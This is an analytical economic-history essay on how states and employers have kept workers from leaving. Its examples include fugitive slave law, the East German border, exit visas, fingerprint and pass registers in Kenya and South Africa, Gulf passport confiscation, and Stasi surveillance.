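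Fugitives made capture harder by resisting it. *Fugitivism* (2016) argues that their unwillingness to be taken helped make violence an important part of Southern culture. Fugitives also had help escaping. A Norfolk newspaper quoted in *The Fugitive Slave Law*, a chapter on the politics of escape, complained that hardly a week passed without news of slaves leaving on Northern ships, many of which had black crews.

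Suppose a man who has escaped to the North is worth $1,200, his owner has an even chance (an invented figure) of finding and arresting him there, and the authorities send back 79 percent of those arrested. Pursuit is then worth 0.5 × 0.79 × $1,200, or $474, so the owner loses money if it costs more than that. If he has 49 other slaves, and a successful escape makes each of them one percentage point more likely to leave for good, he stands to lose another $588 on average, and pursuit is worth about $706 to him.

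This is one reason to expect larger slaveholders to spend more on fugitives. In *American slavery and labour market power*, Naidu (2020) treats the threat of violence against people who try to quit as the defining feature of coerced labor. If he is right, easier escape should also reduce what owners can make people produce. The high rewards near the border fit his view that owners were paying to stop people from quitting, but they don't show whether large owners spent more than small ones.

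### Making the North help

Under a law of 1793, state and federal courts shared the work of returning fugitives, and at first the free states cooperated. In the 1830s and 1840s abolitionists challenged the law in court and hid fugitives. The Supreme Court ruled in 1842 that an owner could seize a fugitive himself but that states didn't have to help. Seven Northern legislatures responded by closing their jails to fugitives or barring their officials from taking part. In 1847 the Virginia politician Charles James Faulkner complained that enslaved people were leaving "in gangs of tens and twenties" and that owners gave up hope once the fugitives reached Pennsylvania. Hummel and Weingast think he exaggerated the numbers.

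The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 created federal commissioners who could issue warrants, employ marshals and order any citizen to help. An owner needed only an affidavit from an official in his home state. The accused person had no right to a jury or even to testify. The commissioner collected $10 from the owner if he ruled the person a fugitive and $5 if he did not. Anyone who obstructed the law faced a $1,000 fine, six months in prison and $1,000 in damages for each fugitive who escaped.

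Congress rejected an amendment by Senator Thomas Pratt of Maryland that would have shifted more of the cost of enforcement to the public. If Northern hostility prevented a fugitive's return, the Treasury would have paid the owner the slave's value and his legal expenses. Senators from the border states tended to support the amendment, but those from farther south objected strongly. A senator from Tennessee warned that it would free the border states' slaves at public expense, because owners who were sure of compensation would have less reason to prevent escapes. Slaveholders farther south wanted the public to help catch fugitives, but they also wanted border owners to keep guarding their slaves.

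### How well the Act worked

In 1853 Pleasant Ellington, a slaveholder from Missouri, went to Indianapolis to claim John Freeman, who he said had escaped from him 17 years earlier. Under the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 the case should have taken hours, but the commissioner let Freeman's lawyers take part, adjourned for nine weeks and then released him. Wingert (2023), in *Fugitive Slave Renditions and the Proslavery Crisis of Confidence in Federalism, 1850–1860*, found that two thirds of the people arrested under the Act had lawyers. Black-led committees prolonged hearings and brought charges against slaveholders and federal officers in state courts. Wingert concludes that most owners decided against pursuit because they expected it to cost nearly as much as the fugitive would sell for, or more.

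Historians long relied on Stanley Campbell's count of 191 federal fugitive slave cases, of which 157 ended with someone's return to slavery. Wingert removed duplicates and cases that weren't federal, leaving 135 cases and 107 returns. Courts sent back 79 percent of the people the authorities arrested, but that was only about ten people a year, roughly 1 percent of the escapes the census recorded. Four commissioners were responsible for half of the returns. These figures leave out people whom owners seized without going to a commissioner.

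The government sometimes spent heavily to return a single fugitive. In Boston in 1854, soldiers guarded Anthony Burns on his way from the courthouse to the ship that took him back to Virginia, which cost the public far more than he would have sold for. An owner paying for the soldiers himself would probably have given up, so the case fits Hummel's claim that socialized enforcement continued after its cost exceeded its financial return.

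The Act still seems to have affected prices. Lennon (2016), in *Slave Escape, Prices, and the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850*, compared slave prices before and after the Act, reasoning that it mattered most near the free states. He estimates that it raised prices in the northern slave states by up to 35 percent relative to those farther south. The upper estimate seems large for Richmond, where prices had seldom been that far below Charleston's. In an earlier version of the paper, Lennon found that 25 to 33 percent of the regional price difference disappeared. This is closer to what happened in Richmond, where the usual gap of about 10 percent shrank to 6.5 percent in 1856–1860.

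Lennon also found fewer advertisements for runaways and lower rewards after the Act. These could mean that fewer people were escaping or that owners had stopped trying to get them back. The rise in prices suggests that fewer were escaping, since buyers wouldn't have paid more for people they expected to lose. The census figures are also consistent with fewer escapes. They show 803 in 1860, compared with the 1,248 there would have been at the 1850 rate, though the count was poor in both years.

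Time disagrees, arguing that there is little evidence the Act strengthened slavery in practice. Wingert's low count of returns seems to support this, but a law that returns few people can still deter many from trying to escape. The Act may also have helped owners who seized people privately. It probably made slaves in the border states more valuable to their owners, but this doesn't show that slavery depended on it in Mississippi, where the risk of escape was tiny. Hummel and Weingast argue that the Act's wider importance was political. If slavery kept shrinking in the border states, those states might stop defending it, and the South would lose its power to block hostile laws in the Senate. The Act made this political problem worse. Baker notes in *Fugitive Slave Act of 1850* that Congress meant the law to reduce tension between North and South, but it increased tension instead.

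### What happened when enforcement collapsed

The Civil War took away much of this enforcement. In May 1861 three men escaped to Fort Monroe in Virginia, and the Union commander refused to return them. After that, many fugitives needed to reach only a Union camp instead of a free state, and hundreds of thousands did so during the war. The Confederate army also took white men who would have worked as overseers or served on patrols. In October 1862 the Confederate Congress exempted from the army one white man on many plantations with at least twenty slaves. The army was short of soldiers, but Congress evidently thought overseers were worth keeping at home, and other men had to fight in their place.

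This supports the view that slavery needed constant enforcement, but enslaved people became harder to guard at the same time as safety came closer, so it can't show which change mattered more. Nor did enforcement decline everywhere. According to EBSCO's *Slave patrols*, patrols became more active during the war and often joined forces with local militias. The Union army removed guards, and it could also protect fugitives from anyone who came after them.

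The effect of enforcement on work is clearer after the war. Hummel cites an estimate by the economists Roger Ransom and Richard Sutch that former slaves' labor fell by almost a third. Women and children left the fields, old people could stop working, and many men gained more control over their hours as sharecroppers. Other causes, such as the disruption of the Southern economy, may explain some of the fall. But freed people still faced restrictive laws and violence, so they may have worked more than they wanted to. The fall still suggests that enforcement had made people work much more than they otherwise would have.

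Allen and colleagues used a model of the 1860 economy to separate the effects of emancipation from those of the war. In the model, emancipation shrinks Southern agriculture by 29 percent, which fits the prediction that owners produce less when people can leave. But total American output rises by 9.1 percent, because many freed people move to more productive jobs in manufacturing, services and the North. Slaveholders lose all their profits from slavery. The black population actually moved less than the model predicts. Allen and colleagues suggest that family ties, racial violence and the Black Codes, laws that restricted freed people's movement and work, may have kept people where they were.

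## Walls, exit visas and emigration bans

The Black Codes made it harder for freed people to change employers. A state can go further and stop everybody from leaving the country. A closed border can hurt even the majority who would never emigrate, because employers and officials no longer have to compete with what people could get abroad.

In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, an employer's guns worsen his own workers' outside option, while a closed border lowers ū, the level that option starts from, for all workers. A lower ū also makes private coercion more profitable. In the mining example, the employer responds by buying more guns, so the miner loses more than he would from the closed border alone.

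### Why a state gains more from a wall than an employer does

The cost of supervising work rises with the number of workers, but the cost of guarding a border depends mainly on its length, which grows more slowly than the population inside. If N people live in a square territory with d people per square kilometer, the border is 4√(N/d) kilometers long. At the same density, a territory with a hundred times as many people has a border only ten times as long.

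Suppose there are 100 people per square kilometer, a guarded border costs 100,000 per kilometer each year, and supervising one person's work costs 200. (These figures are invented.)

| People inside | Length of border | Border cost per person | Supervision cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 40 km | 400 | 200 |
| 1,000,000 | 400 km | 40 | 200 |
| 16,000,000 | 1,600 km | 10 | 200 |

If closing the border earns whoever pays for it an extra 100 a year per person before costs, an employer with 10,000 workers loses 300 per worker after paying for it. A state with 16 million people gains 90 per person, or 1.44 billion in total. The employer could build a shorter fence by housing workers in a compound, but he would have to pay for the housing. If he fenced off a whole district instead, rival employers inside it would get cheaper labor without paying for the fence. A state that owns most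 of the large employers, as East Germany did, keeps much of the gain from cheaper labor.

A wall doesn't make anyone work, so the state still needs supervisors. Part of its cost also varies, because the state needs more patrols when more people want to get out.

### Who left East Germany

Around 2.7 million people left East Germany for the West between 1949 and August 1961, according to German History in Documents and Images. *Macht und Ohnmacht der Todesgrenze* (Schultke 2000) counts 835,617 departures from 1957 to 1960 alone. About half of the refugees in those years were under 25, and fewer than a tenth were pensioners. Time magazine's contemporary report, *The Bone in Russia's Throat*, put the losses at over 16,000 engineers since 1954 and 5,107 doctors, dentists and veterinarians in six years.

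The East German government had tried to stop people from leaving. In 1952 it closed off a strip along the border with West Germany and forced out residents it distrusted. From 1957, leaving without permission could bring up to three years in prison, according to East Side Gallery Exhibition's *Building and Expanding the Wall*. These measures failed because people could still cross from East to West Berlin. While that easier route was open, fortifying the border with West Germany did little to worsen anyone's outside option.

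The East German government closed that gap on 13 August 1961. Schultke reports that the number of refugees fell from 47,433 in August to 2,420 in December. The table uses figures from German History in Documents and Images' *Statistics on East German Resettlers, Refugees, and Escapees (1961–1990)*. Most of those who left without permission and without crossing the fortifications went through other countries.

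| Year | All departures | With permission | Through the fortifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 21,356 | 4,615 | 5,761 |
| 1970 | 17,519 | 12,472 | 901 |
| 1973 | 15,189 | 8,667 | 1,842 |
| 1983 | 11,343 | 7,729 | 228 |
| 1985 | 24,912 | 18,752 | 160 |
| 1988 | 39,832 | 29,033 | 590 |

From 1962 to 1988, departures from East Germany averaged about 21,000 a year, a tenth of the rate in the late 1950s. Two thirds of those who left had permission. The government could now choose who left, and it mostly chose people past working age. The share of refugees aged 65 or over rose from 7.3 percent in 1961 to 25.8 percent in 1962, according to German History in Documents and Images' *The Age Distribution of Refugees from the Soviet Occupation Zone*.

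### What the border cost

East Germany's border fence cost much less than the troops who guarded it. Mesh fencing cost about 151,800 East German marks per kilometer, and BAOR Locations' *Inner German Border* lists 1,283 kilometers of it in 1983, for a total of roughly 195 million marks. Spending on the border troops was nearly a billion marks in that year alone, up from 600 million in 1970. The full cost of the troops was higher still, because many were conscripts who could have produced more elsewhere than the army paid them.

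Schultke puts the border troops at about 50,000 from the late 1950s until 1989, with about 38,000 at the border with West Germany, excluding staff and training regiments. *Facts & Figures*, a summary of data on the Berlin Wall, lists about 13,000 for Berlin and its surroundings. Together these exceed Schultke's total, so the two counts may overlap or use different definitions. East Germany had about 17 million residents, or one border soldier for every 340 people. In the earlier example of coerced labor, one guard could watch only four or eight people.

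Schultke calls the effort grotesque, because in 1987 the authorities arrested only 454 people at the border with West Germany. East German economists calculated in early 1989 that each arrest cost 2.1 million marks, three times what an average working person was worth to the state. But arrests are a poor measure of what the border achieved, since its main effect was to deter people from trying to cross.

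A better comparison uses the economists' own figure of 700,000 marks per working person. At that value, spending a billion marks a year was worthwhile if it kept about 1,400 workers in the country. In the late 1950s about 209,000 people left each year. Around 60 percent of them had jobs, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Occupational Breakdown of Refugee Movement in Percentages (1952–1961)*, so the country was losing about 125,000 workers a year. The border troops were therefore worth their cost if they stopped little more than 1 percent of those workers from leaving. People might not have kept leaving at that rate for decades, but the rate could have fallen a long way before the border became a bad investment for the government.

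Guards at the fence were only part of the system. The authorities made 1,732 arrests for attempted escape in 1987. The police, the Stasi (the secret police) and volunteers helped catch over 60 percent of these people on the way to the border. That year, 288 people got through the fortifications. If the two figures cover the same kinds of attempts, about one in seven succeeded. Suppose someone valued life in the West at 100 more than staying, and expected arrest to leave him 50 worse off than staying. He would gain 100 by leaving through an open border, but an attempt at those odds would have an expected value of about −29, so he would stay.

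Estimates of deaths differ because researchers disagree about whom to include. *Facts & Figures* gives at least 140 at the Berlin Wall. For the whole border, Schultke reports 265 cases in which prosecutors registered deaths from guns, mines or automatic devices, and 943 deaths documented by a victims' association that also counted accidents.

### Automatic firing devices

In the early 1970s East Germany began mounting the SM-70 on its border fence. The device was a cone filled with explosive and about 80 pieces of steel, which it fired along the fence when someone pulled or cut a wire. The usual count is some 60,000 installed by the early 1980s, though BAOR Locations gives about 37,200 for 1983. East Germany never used them in Berlin, according to *Border regime*, the city's account of the fortifications.

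The SM-70 could detect and shoot a person with no guard present. Installing it along 440 kilometers of border cost about 44 million marks. At roughly 20,000 marks a year per soldier, replacing 220 soldiers for ten years would have covered that cost. The government instead kept the same number of troops and added the devices, which made the border more dangerous to cross. This is an example of the scale effect.

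It is hard to tell how many escapes the devices prevented. Successful crossings fell from 901 in 1970 to 228 in 1983, but they had already fallen by more than four fifths between 1962 and 1970, and the government was also building better fences. Crossings did not jump after the government removed the devices. There were 160 in 1985, the first full year without them, and 288 in 1987. By then an alarm fence and more dogs had replaced the devices, so these figures show that the government could do without them, not that they were useless.

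The political damage from the SM-70 mines was much clearer. East Germany denied that they existed. In March 1976 Michael Gartenschläger, a former political prisoner living in West Germany, took one off the fence as proof, according to Stasi-Mediathek's *Information zum Diebstahl von 2 Schützenminen vom Typ SM 70*. A Stasi unit shot him dead when he came back for another. The government wanted its citizens to fear the fence without foreigners having proof of what was on it.

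Erich Honecker, the East German leader, announced in October 1983 that the devices would be removed, and they were gone by the end of 1984. Chronik der Mauer, an online chronicle of the Wall, attributes the decision to a United Nations convention that banned the use of such weapons against civilians and was about to take effect for East Germany. Schultke puts more weight on criticism from foreign governments and Western television, which most East Germans could watch. Money may have mattered too. According to Stasi-Mediathek, West German banks lent East Germany a billion marks in July 1983, when it was close to bankruptcy and other Western lenders had turned it down. The timing suggests that Honecker wanted to stay on good terms with his creditors, but it doesn't prove that he traded the devices for the loan.

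The guards kept their guns and their orders to shoot. Shootings also caused outrage, but the government could deny that it had given such an order. Its defense minister did so before Honecker lifted the order in April 1989, according to Stasi-Mediathek's *Protokoll über die Rücksprache beim Minister für Nationale Verteidigung*. It was harder to deny 60,000 devices bolted to a fence. The devices also couldn't call out a warning, and birds, deer and falling branches set them off, but unlike some guards, they couldn't flee to the West. The leadership kept looking for ways to automate the border, and in 1988 it considered a plan for infrared barriers and vibration detectors. These would have detected people without killing them, so guards would still have had to make the arrests.

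### Control by paperwork

Under an exit visa system, people need the state's permission to leave. The cost of running the system depends on how many people apply, and the state can shift some of it to others. In the Soviet Union, applicants needed a reference from their employer and often their parents' consent, so colleagues and relatives did some of the screening. Many applicants lost their jobs, which deterred others from applying.

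Paperwork also lets a government change the number of departures quickly. About 51,000 Jews left the Soviet Union in 1979, but fewer than 1,000 did in 1984. The government reduced the number by refusing applications, without building or guarding anything new. This worked only because people couldn't easily leave without a visa. It also hurt the Soviet Union politically, because a 1974 American trade law tied normal trade terms to freedom to emigrate.

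Eritrea still requires exit visas and rarely grants them to people of conscription age. National service officially lasts 18 months but can continue for many years, so the visa rule helps the state keep cheap labor. The border is much less secure than East Germany's was, and hundreds of thousands of Eritreans have left, many of them on foot. When the crossings to Ethiopia opened for a few months in 2018, thousands went through within weeks.

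North Korea requires permits to leave, guards its border, and requires permission for many journeys inside the country. It has added hundreds of kilometers of fencing along the Chinese border since 2020. As in East Germany, the new barriers came with more guard posts. South Korea counted 1,047 arrivals from the North in 2019, 63 in 2021 and 236 in 2024. The fences probably account for part of the fall in arrivals, but pandemic restrictions and tighter surveillance in China also made the journey harder.

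### Exit and voice

People who dislike how a country is run can leave or protest. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called these responses exit and voice, and argued that easy exit often weakens voice, because the people most likely to protest may be the first to go. A ruler who closes the border may therefore keep opponents as well as workers.

Hirschman (1978) suggested in *Exit, Voice, and the State* that mass emigration before the First World War made it easier for European states to become more democratic, because many of the radicals their rulers feared had left for America.

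Even after they built the Wall, East Germany's rulers let some critics leave or forced them out to weaken dissent. They let West Germany buy the freedom of more than 31,000 political prisoners between 1964 and 1989. The closed border made these deals possible, because nobody would have paid to get people out if they could simply leave. In June 1983 the rulers also deported Roland Jahn, a member of a peace group, according to Chronik der Mauer.

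In 1989 leaving and protesting reinforced each other. That May the East German defense minister told Erich Honecker that Hungary planned to dismantle the 260-kilometer alarm fence on its border with Austria, at a cost of only 5 to 5.7 million marks (Keßler 1989, *Schreiben von DDR-Verteidigungsminister Heinz Keßler an Erich Honecker*). East Germans could travel to Hungary fairly easily, so Hungary's decision undermined a border system that cost East Germany about a billion marks a year. Thousands left through Hungary over the summer, while crowds in Leipzig and other cities demanded change, some chanting that they were staying.

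Hirschman (1993) revised his account in response, having earlier treated exit and voice mainly as alternatives. In East Germany, private emigration and public protest together brought down the government. One reason is that people who stayed could learn from the departures how many others were unhappy. Pfaff (2006), in *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany*, develops a theory of how departures affect collective action. Departures can encourage protest in this way, but they can also remove the people who would have organized it.

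It is hard to tell from East Germany's case whether a wall protects a ruler from revolt, because East Germans were unusual in automatically having the right to live and work in a richer country that spoke the same language. A government whose emigrants had nowhere so attractive to go might have survived opening its border.

### When a ruler prefers open exit

Suppose a ruler gains T a year from a resident's taxes and labor, spends M on services and policing for him, and would receive R if he moved abroad. Considering that person alone, the ruler does better by letting him go if

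R > T − M.

If T is 300, M is 150 and R is 50, the ruler loses 100 by letting a resident leave. If the resident is a dissident who costs 400 to watch, the ruler gains 150. A pensioner may also cost more than he pays in tax. This fits East Germany's practice of keeping engineers, letting pensioners leave and selling political prisoners.

Remittances, the money that emigrants send home, raise R. Eritrea asks citizens abroad to pay 2 percent of their income and can refuse them consular services if they don't, so it earns something even from people who left illegally. North Korea sends workers abroad under supervision and takes most of their pay. The workers' families usually stay behind, which discourages defection and costs the state much less than a guard for each worker. But remittances can also make families at home less dependent on state jobs and rations, so the ruler gains money but loses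 some control.

The formula leaves out the effect on those who stay. They can demand more if they know they can leave, so a ruler who would be glad to see one person go may still want to keep the border closed. Selling or granting individual permits limits this gain in bargaining power, but it can also encourage more people to apply. East Germany let 34,982 people leave legally in 1984, more than four times as many as the year before. If the aim was to get rid of everyone who wanted to go, it failed, because another 29,033 left with permission in 1988.

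## Identity papers, fingerprints and registers as labor control

A border fence stops people from leaving a country but not from moving around inside it. A worker who runs from a farm to a distant town can give a false name, and nobody there will know he has broken a contract. Identity papers and registers let strangers identify him, so his old employer no longer has to search for him.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a runaway has to deal with 20 strangers in a year, such as employers, landlords and policemen, who would report him if they knew who he was. If each has a 5 percent chance of finding out, he has about a 36 percent chance of going unreported for the year. If everyone must show papers and each stranger's chance of finding out rises to 20 percent, his chance falls to about 1 percent. His outside option is now much worse, although his old employer has hired no more guards.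 The employer can also punish him in places the employer has never visited, by having other firms refuse him work.

### Identity, history and permission

Papers can prove who someone is, record what he has done, or show that he has permission to be somewhere. The table shows how the main systems combined these functions.

| System | How it identified the holder | What it recorded | Whose permission he needed |
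|---|---|---|---|
| American slave pass | Name | Little or nothing | His owner's, to travel |
| Charleston slave badge | Number | Trade and year | His owner's and the city's, to work for hire |
| Kenyan kipande | Fingerprints | Past employers | His last employer's, to take another job |
| South African reference book | Photograph and fingerprints | Jobs, taxes and residence | Officials', to stay in a town |
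| Soviet internal passport | Name, later a photograph | Place of residence | The police's, to live in a city |
| Chinese household registration | Household record | Family and home district | Officials', to move to a city |
| Gulf employer's sponsorship | Passport | Current employer | Often his employer's, to change jobs or leave |

The need for permission to change jobs does most to tie a worker to an employer. Even a perfect fingerprint record wouldn't stop a man from changing jobs if no employer or official cared where he had worked before.

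### Slave passes and badges

The passes that Southern patrols checked were usually handwritten notes, so anyone who could write could forge one. Frederick Douglass wrote passes for himself and several others in Maryland in 1836, but somebody betrayed their plan. Two years later he escaped by train with papers borrowed from a free black sailor. Douglass didn't look much like the man described in the papers, but the conductor barely glanced at them.

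Charleston had a more elaborate system for enslaved people whose owners hired them out. A 1783 law required owners to register these workers and pay a fee, and from 1786 the workers had to wear a visible badge (Searchable Museum, *Slavery and Freedom in Charleston*). Owners had to renew the registration every year and often quoted the badge number in advertisements for runaways (Smithsonian Magazine). Free black people also had to register and wear badges (College of Charleston, *I am interested in slave badges/tags, do you have any information?*), which probably made it harder for a runaway to pass as free.

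The South Carolina Encyclopedia's *Slave Badges* reports that up to a quarter of Charleston's enslaved people wore badges in some years, and that badge sales added significantly to the city's income. So slaveholders paid for at least part of this enforcement, whereas their neighbors bore much of the cost of the patrols. The badges also made it easier for owners to hire people out. Searchable Museum's *Charleston Slave Badge* notes that being hired out sometimes let enslaved people earn money to buy their freedom.

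A slave badge had a number but no name, so a runaway could take it off or wear someone else's. Richmond, Savannah and Wilmington had similar badge laws, but no badges from those cities survive. In The Seattle Times' *Slave tags shed light on grim chapter* (2003), a researcher named Greene says he can't tell whether those cities used other materials or never enforced the laws.

### Kenya's fingerprint register

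Fingerprints made it much harder to use somebody else's papers. After the First World War, European farmers in Kenya wanted more African workers than their wages attracted. The colonial government raised taxes that Africans had to pay in cash and pressed chiefs to send men out to work. Many of the men deserted. This was already a crime, but Leys (1924) explains in *Kenya* that men avoided punishment by giving recruiters false names and hiding in villages where nobody knew them.

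By 1920 the government required African men who left their reserves to give their fingerprints and carry an identity card, or kipande, according to *Biometrics, Race Making, and White Exceptionalism* (Weitzberg 2020). Employers wrote each man's work history on the card. A man caught without his papers faced a month in prison or a fine of 20 shillings, about two months' wages.

It takes only one comparison to check that a man owns the card he is carrying. If he has thrown it away and taken a new name, a clerk has to search the whole register. The Henry system, which British officials and their Indian assistants had developed in Bengal, made this practical by sorting sets of ten fingerprints into 1,024 groups according to which fingers had a whorl pattern. Kenya had taken 395,710 sets for permanent certificates by the end of 1923, according to Hansard (1925), the record of debates in the British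 Parliament. Divided evenly into 1,024 groups, that would be 386 sets in each. (Real groups vary a lot in size, and clerks divide the large ones further.)

Employers reported 3,595 deserters in 1921, and the authorities traced and punished 77 percent of them, or about 2,770. The register cost £20,000 a year, so if its only purpose had been to catch deserters, each one caught would have cost about £7, more than a year's wages for many laborers. It was worth that much to employers only if it also deterred desertion or if someone else was paying. Africans helped fund the register used to catch them, since they paid over £500,000 a year in hut and poll taxes, while the government spent only £24,000 a year on their education.

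Some evidence suggests that the register deterred desertion. Employers reported 149 deserters in December 1922, half the monthly average for 1921. Leys, a critic of the colonial government, called the register a brilliant success in this respect. But December may have been an unusual month, and a slump had left fewer other jobs for deserters to find.

The work history also affected men who never deserted. Weitzberg quotes the historian Tiyambe Zeleza, who argues that the government designed the kipande partly to standardize low wages. A man could hardly bargain for 14 shillings a month if his papers showed that he took 8 from his last employer. Officials received complaints in the 1920s that employers were abusing the system, and in 1937 the government regulated the color of ink on the card, probably to stop employers from sending each other coded warnings about workers.

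### What the Kenyan register couldn't do

Later figures make the register look less impressive, because officials couldn't reliably count convictions under the registration law. Courts convicted 4,405 people in 1937, but according to Hansard, an error in mechanical tabulation doubled that figure in the published reports. Two departments also gave different totals for 1936, 4,797 and 5,090. Weitzberg notes that officials never registered the whole population and thinks some historians have exaggerated how well the system worked.

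A runaway who stayed with relatives and didn't look for work had no reason to show anyone his papers, so the government also punished people who helped runaways. From December 1938, the maximum fine was £10 for harboring a runaway and £150 for luring a worker away from his employer. At the top wage for unskilled men, £150 was almost 18 years' pay, but this fine was presumably aimed at rival employers, as the American fines for enticement were.

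Africans objected to the kipande from the start. An MP told Parliament that Kenya's chief native commissioner had reported how much people detested it (Hansard, 1923). After the Second World War, African representatives demanded its abolition, but the colonial government replied that some form of registration was essential, partly for Africans' own good (Hansard records both positions). When the government extended fingerprinting to everyone in the late 1940s, white settlers protested too.

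After registering people of every race, the government could still single out one ethnic group for closer control. In 1953, during the Mau Mau uprising, labor offices issued special "History of Employment" cards to Kikuyu workers outside their reserves (Hansard, 1953).

### South Africa's reference books

The pass system in South Africa's gold-mining region also served employers at public expense. In the 1890s the Transvaal government accepted pass regulations that mineowners had drafted, according to Levy's *The state, mineowners and labour regulation in the Transvaal, 1887-1906*. British officials made the system more ambitious after they conquered the territory. Breckenridge's *Confounding the Documentary State* quotes the official responsible for African affairs, who wanted a record of "the whole of a man's service, his movements and character" to prevent desertion.

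Separate passes and contracts made it hard to assemble a full record of any one man. In the 1950s the apartheid government replaced them with a single reference book, backed by fingerprints and files at a central bureau in Pretoria. Breckenridge (2005), in *Verwoerd's Bureau of Proof*, treats this as an attempt at total information, in which an official could in principle learn everything about a man by matching him to one file.

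The bureau couldn't keep up with the paperwork. Clerks had to file a record of every new job or address, so the work continued even after everybody had a book. But police didn't need an up-to-date file in Pretoria to arrest someone who had no book or whose book lacked the right stamp. Even with incomplete records, the government controlled people by stopping and arresting them in huge numbers.

Michael Savage, a sociologist, counted more than 17.7 million arrests and prosecutions under the pass laws from 1916 to 1984, an average of over 250,000 a year. The count includes some people more than once. It shows both how harsh the system was and how often people disobeyed it. Many did so because their families needed city wages and could earn little in the rural areas assigned to them. The papers didn't replace police, who still had to stop people, check their books and take them to court. By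 the time the government repealed the pass laws in 1986, millions of black South Africans lived in the cities.

### Residence permits in the Soviet Union and China

The Soviet government introduced internal passports in December 1932, during a famine, and gave them mainly to people in towns. Anyone who wanted to live in a city had to register an address with the police. Most collective farmers got no passport and needed a document from local officials to leave their farms for long. In early 1933, police blocked peasants from fleeing the famine in Ukraine and the North Caucasus. They caught about 220,000 within two months and sent most of them home.

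Even so, the Soviet urban population roughly doubled between 1926 and 1939. Factories needed workers and could arrange papers for recruits, and some peasants simply left. The passport did more to help the state choose who left the farm than to keep everyone there. From 1939, employers also kept each worker's labor book, which recorded every job the worker had held. Quitting without permission became a crime in 1940, and courts had convicted over 300,000 people of it by the end of that year. The government didn't extend passports to all collective farmers until the 1970s.

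China's household registration system, or hukou, shows that a register's power over workers depends on what they need it to obtain. Under a 1958 law, people needed official approval to move from the countryside to a city. City residents got their grain through ration coupons, so someone who moved without approval could struggle to get food even if the police never caught them. When markets began selling more food in the 1980s, the register became easier to ignore, and millions of villagers moved to cities without changing their registration, though most of the system remained in place. China now has about 300 million migrant workers.

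Until 2003, however, police could still detain migrants who lacked the right papers and send them home. The government abolished that system within months of the death of Sun Zhigang, a young designer who was beaten in custody in Guangzhou. Many cities still restrict migrants' access to local schools and benefits, which can keep parents and children apart without guards to block their movement.

### Passports held by employers in the Gulf

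Employers in the Gulf states have controlled migrant workers by taking their papers. A migrant's right to live in the country usually depends on an employer who sponsors him. If the employer also holds his passport, the migrant can't easily go home or prove who he is. An employer can report a missing worker as a runaway, which may lead the police to detain and deport him. The public therefore pays much of the cost of enforcing the employer's threat.

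Nine in ten low-income migrants surveyed in Qatar said their employers held their passports, the anthropologist Andrew Gardner and his colleagues reported in 2013. Qatar had already banned this, and a later law raised the maximum fine to 25,000 riyals, or about $6,900. But a worker who complains may lose his job, his housing and his right to stay. Rights groups were still reporting confiscated passports in several Gulf states in 2025.

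Removing the employer's veto probably matters more than returning the passport. In 2020 Qatar stopped requiring most workers to get their employer's permission to change jobs, and officials approved more than 300,000 job changes over the next two years, according to the International Labour Organization. This gave workers a better outside option, as the 2011 reform in the United Arab Emirates had done. Kuwait moved in the other direction in July 2025, when it began requiring foreign workers in its private sector to get an exit permit that their employer must approve. A worker there who holds his own passport may therefore still be unable to leave the country.

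### When identification helps the holder

Data Rights Africa notes that Kenyans without an identity card can't open a bank account, register a phone or get a formal job. Officials refuse cards to citizens who also appear in refugee records, a problem known as "double registration". Data Rights Africa describes one victim, Adan, who agreed with his wife to leave his name off their children's birth certificates to protect them from the same problem. In cases like this, more accurate fingerprint matching makes things worse because it links citizens more reliably to the wrong status.

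The same technology can help people claim what they are owed. A record of wages lets a worker prove that his employer underpaid him, and a voter list can stop someone else from voting in his name. South Africa has used fingerprints to pay pensions and grants, including to people who once had to carry reference books. Such uses are becoming cheaper. *Documentary government and mathematical identification* (Breckenridge, 2021) describes African governments that combine inexpensive biometric devices with linked identity numbers, which can let officials in one office use records from another.

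Whether identification helps or controls a worker depends mainly on two conditions. The first is whether an employer or official can take away his papers, or the rights attached to them, when he leaves a job. An identity number and pension record that he can carry to a new job make leaving easier, but leaving is dangerous if his old employer can cancel the right to work attached to that number by reporting him missing. The second is whether he can correct the record without the help of the person who gains from the mistake. A Kenyan laborer in the 1920s had little chance of doing so, because his employer wrote the entry and the next employer read it.

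## From informants to digital surveillance

A government can learn from an identity register where someone lives and works, but not what he says to his friends or whether he is planning a protest. Governments used to need spies and informants to learn those things. Phones, cameras and software now collect much of the same information with far less labor. As with electronic tags, a government may use the savings to control more people.

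### The Stasi and its informers

In October 1989 East Germany's Stasi had about 91,000 full-time staff, according to the German Federal Archives' *Staatssicherheit. Ein Lesebuch zur DDR-Geheimpolizei*. That was one for every 180 residents, while the Soviet KGB had one for nearly 600. Around 189,000 people also worked for the Stasi as unofficial informers, according to DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008), so about one resident in 60 worked for it in some role. Not all of them spied on people, since the full-time staff included passport officers at the border and sales assistants on the estate where the country's leaders lived.

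The Stasi failed to foresee the uprising of June 1953, which Soviet tanks put down. Afterwards it reported to the leadership on everything from railway accidents and pub fights to jokes about the party leader. It had about 16,000 staff in 1956 and grew fastest between 1968 and 1982, when East Germans had more contact with visitors and pen friends from the West. From 1983 the government lacked the money to expand it much further.

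Informers kept their ordinary jobs and reported on friends, neighbors and colleagues at regular secret meetings with a Stasi officer. The Stasi chose its informers and generally turned volunteers away. Some agreed out of conviction and others for personal advantage, and the Stasi rarely had to force anyone. It used their reports to make arrests, but also to keep students out of university, block promotions and spread damaging rumors. Its officers also opened mail and secretly broke into apartments, according to the BStU, the agency that managed the Stasi's files.

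This surveillance may have done lasting damage. Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, compared neighboring counties on either side of a district border. The central government ran almost everything else in East Germany, but each Stasi district office decided how to watch its own territory, so similar counties could have different numbers of informers. The average county had 38 active informers per 10,000 residents. People who had lived in a county with 14 more than that, a typical difference, earned about 84 euros a month less after reunification and spent 1.4 percentage points more of their time unemployed. They also trusted strangers slightly less and were 4.5 percentage points less likely to say they would vote.

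These results depend heavily on the border comparison. Across all counties, people trusted strangers a little more where there were more informers. Lichter and his coauthors suggest that the Stasi recruited more informers where people trusted each other and the economy had more potential, which would hide the damage in a simple comparison. Districts with many informers may also have had more phone taps or arrests, so the estimates probably reflect heavier Stasi activity in general.

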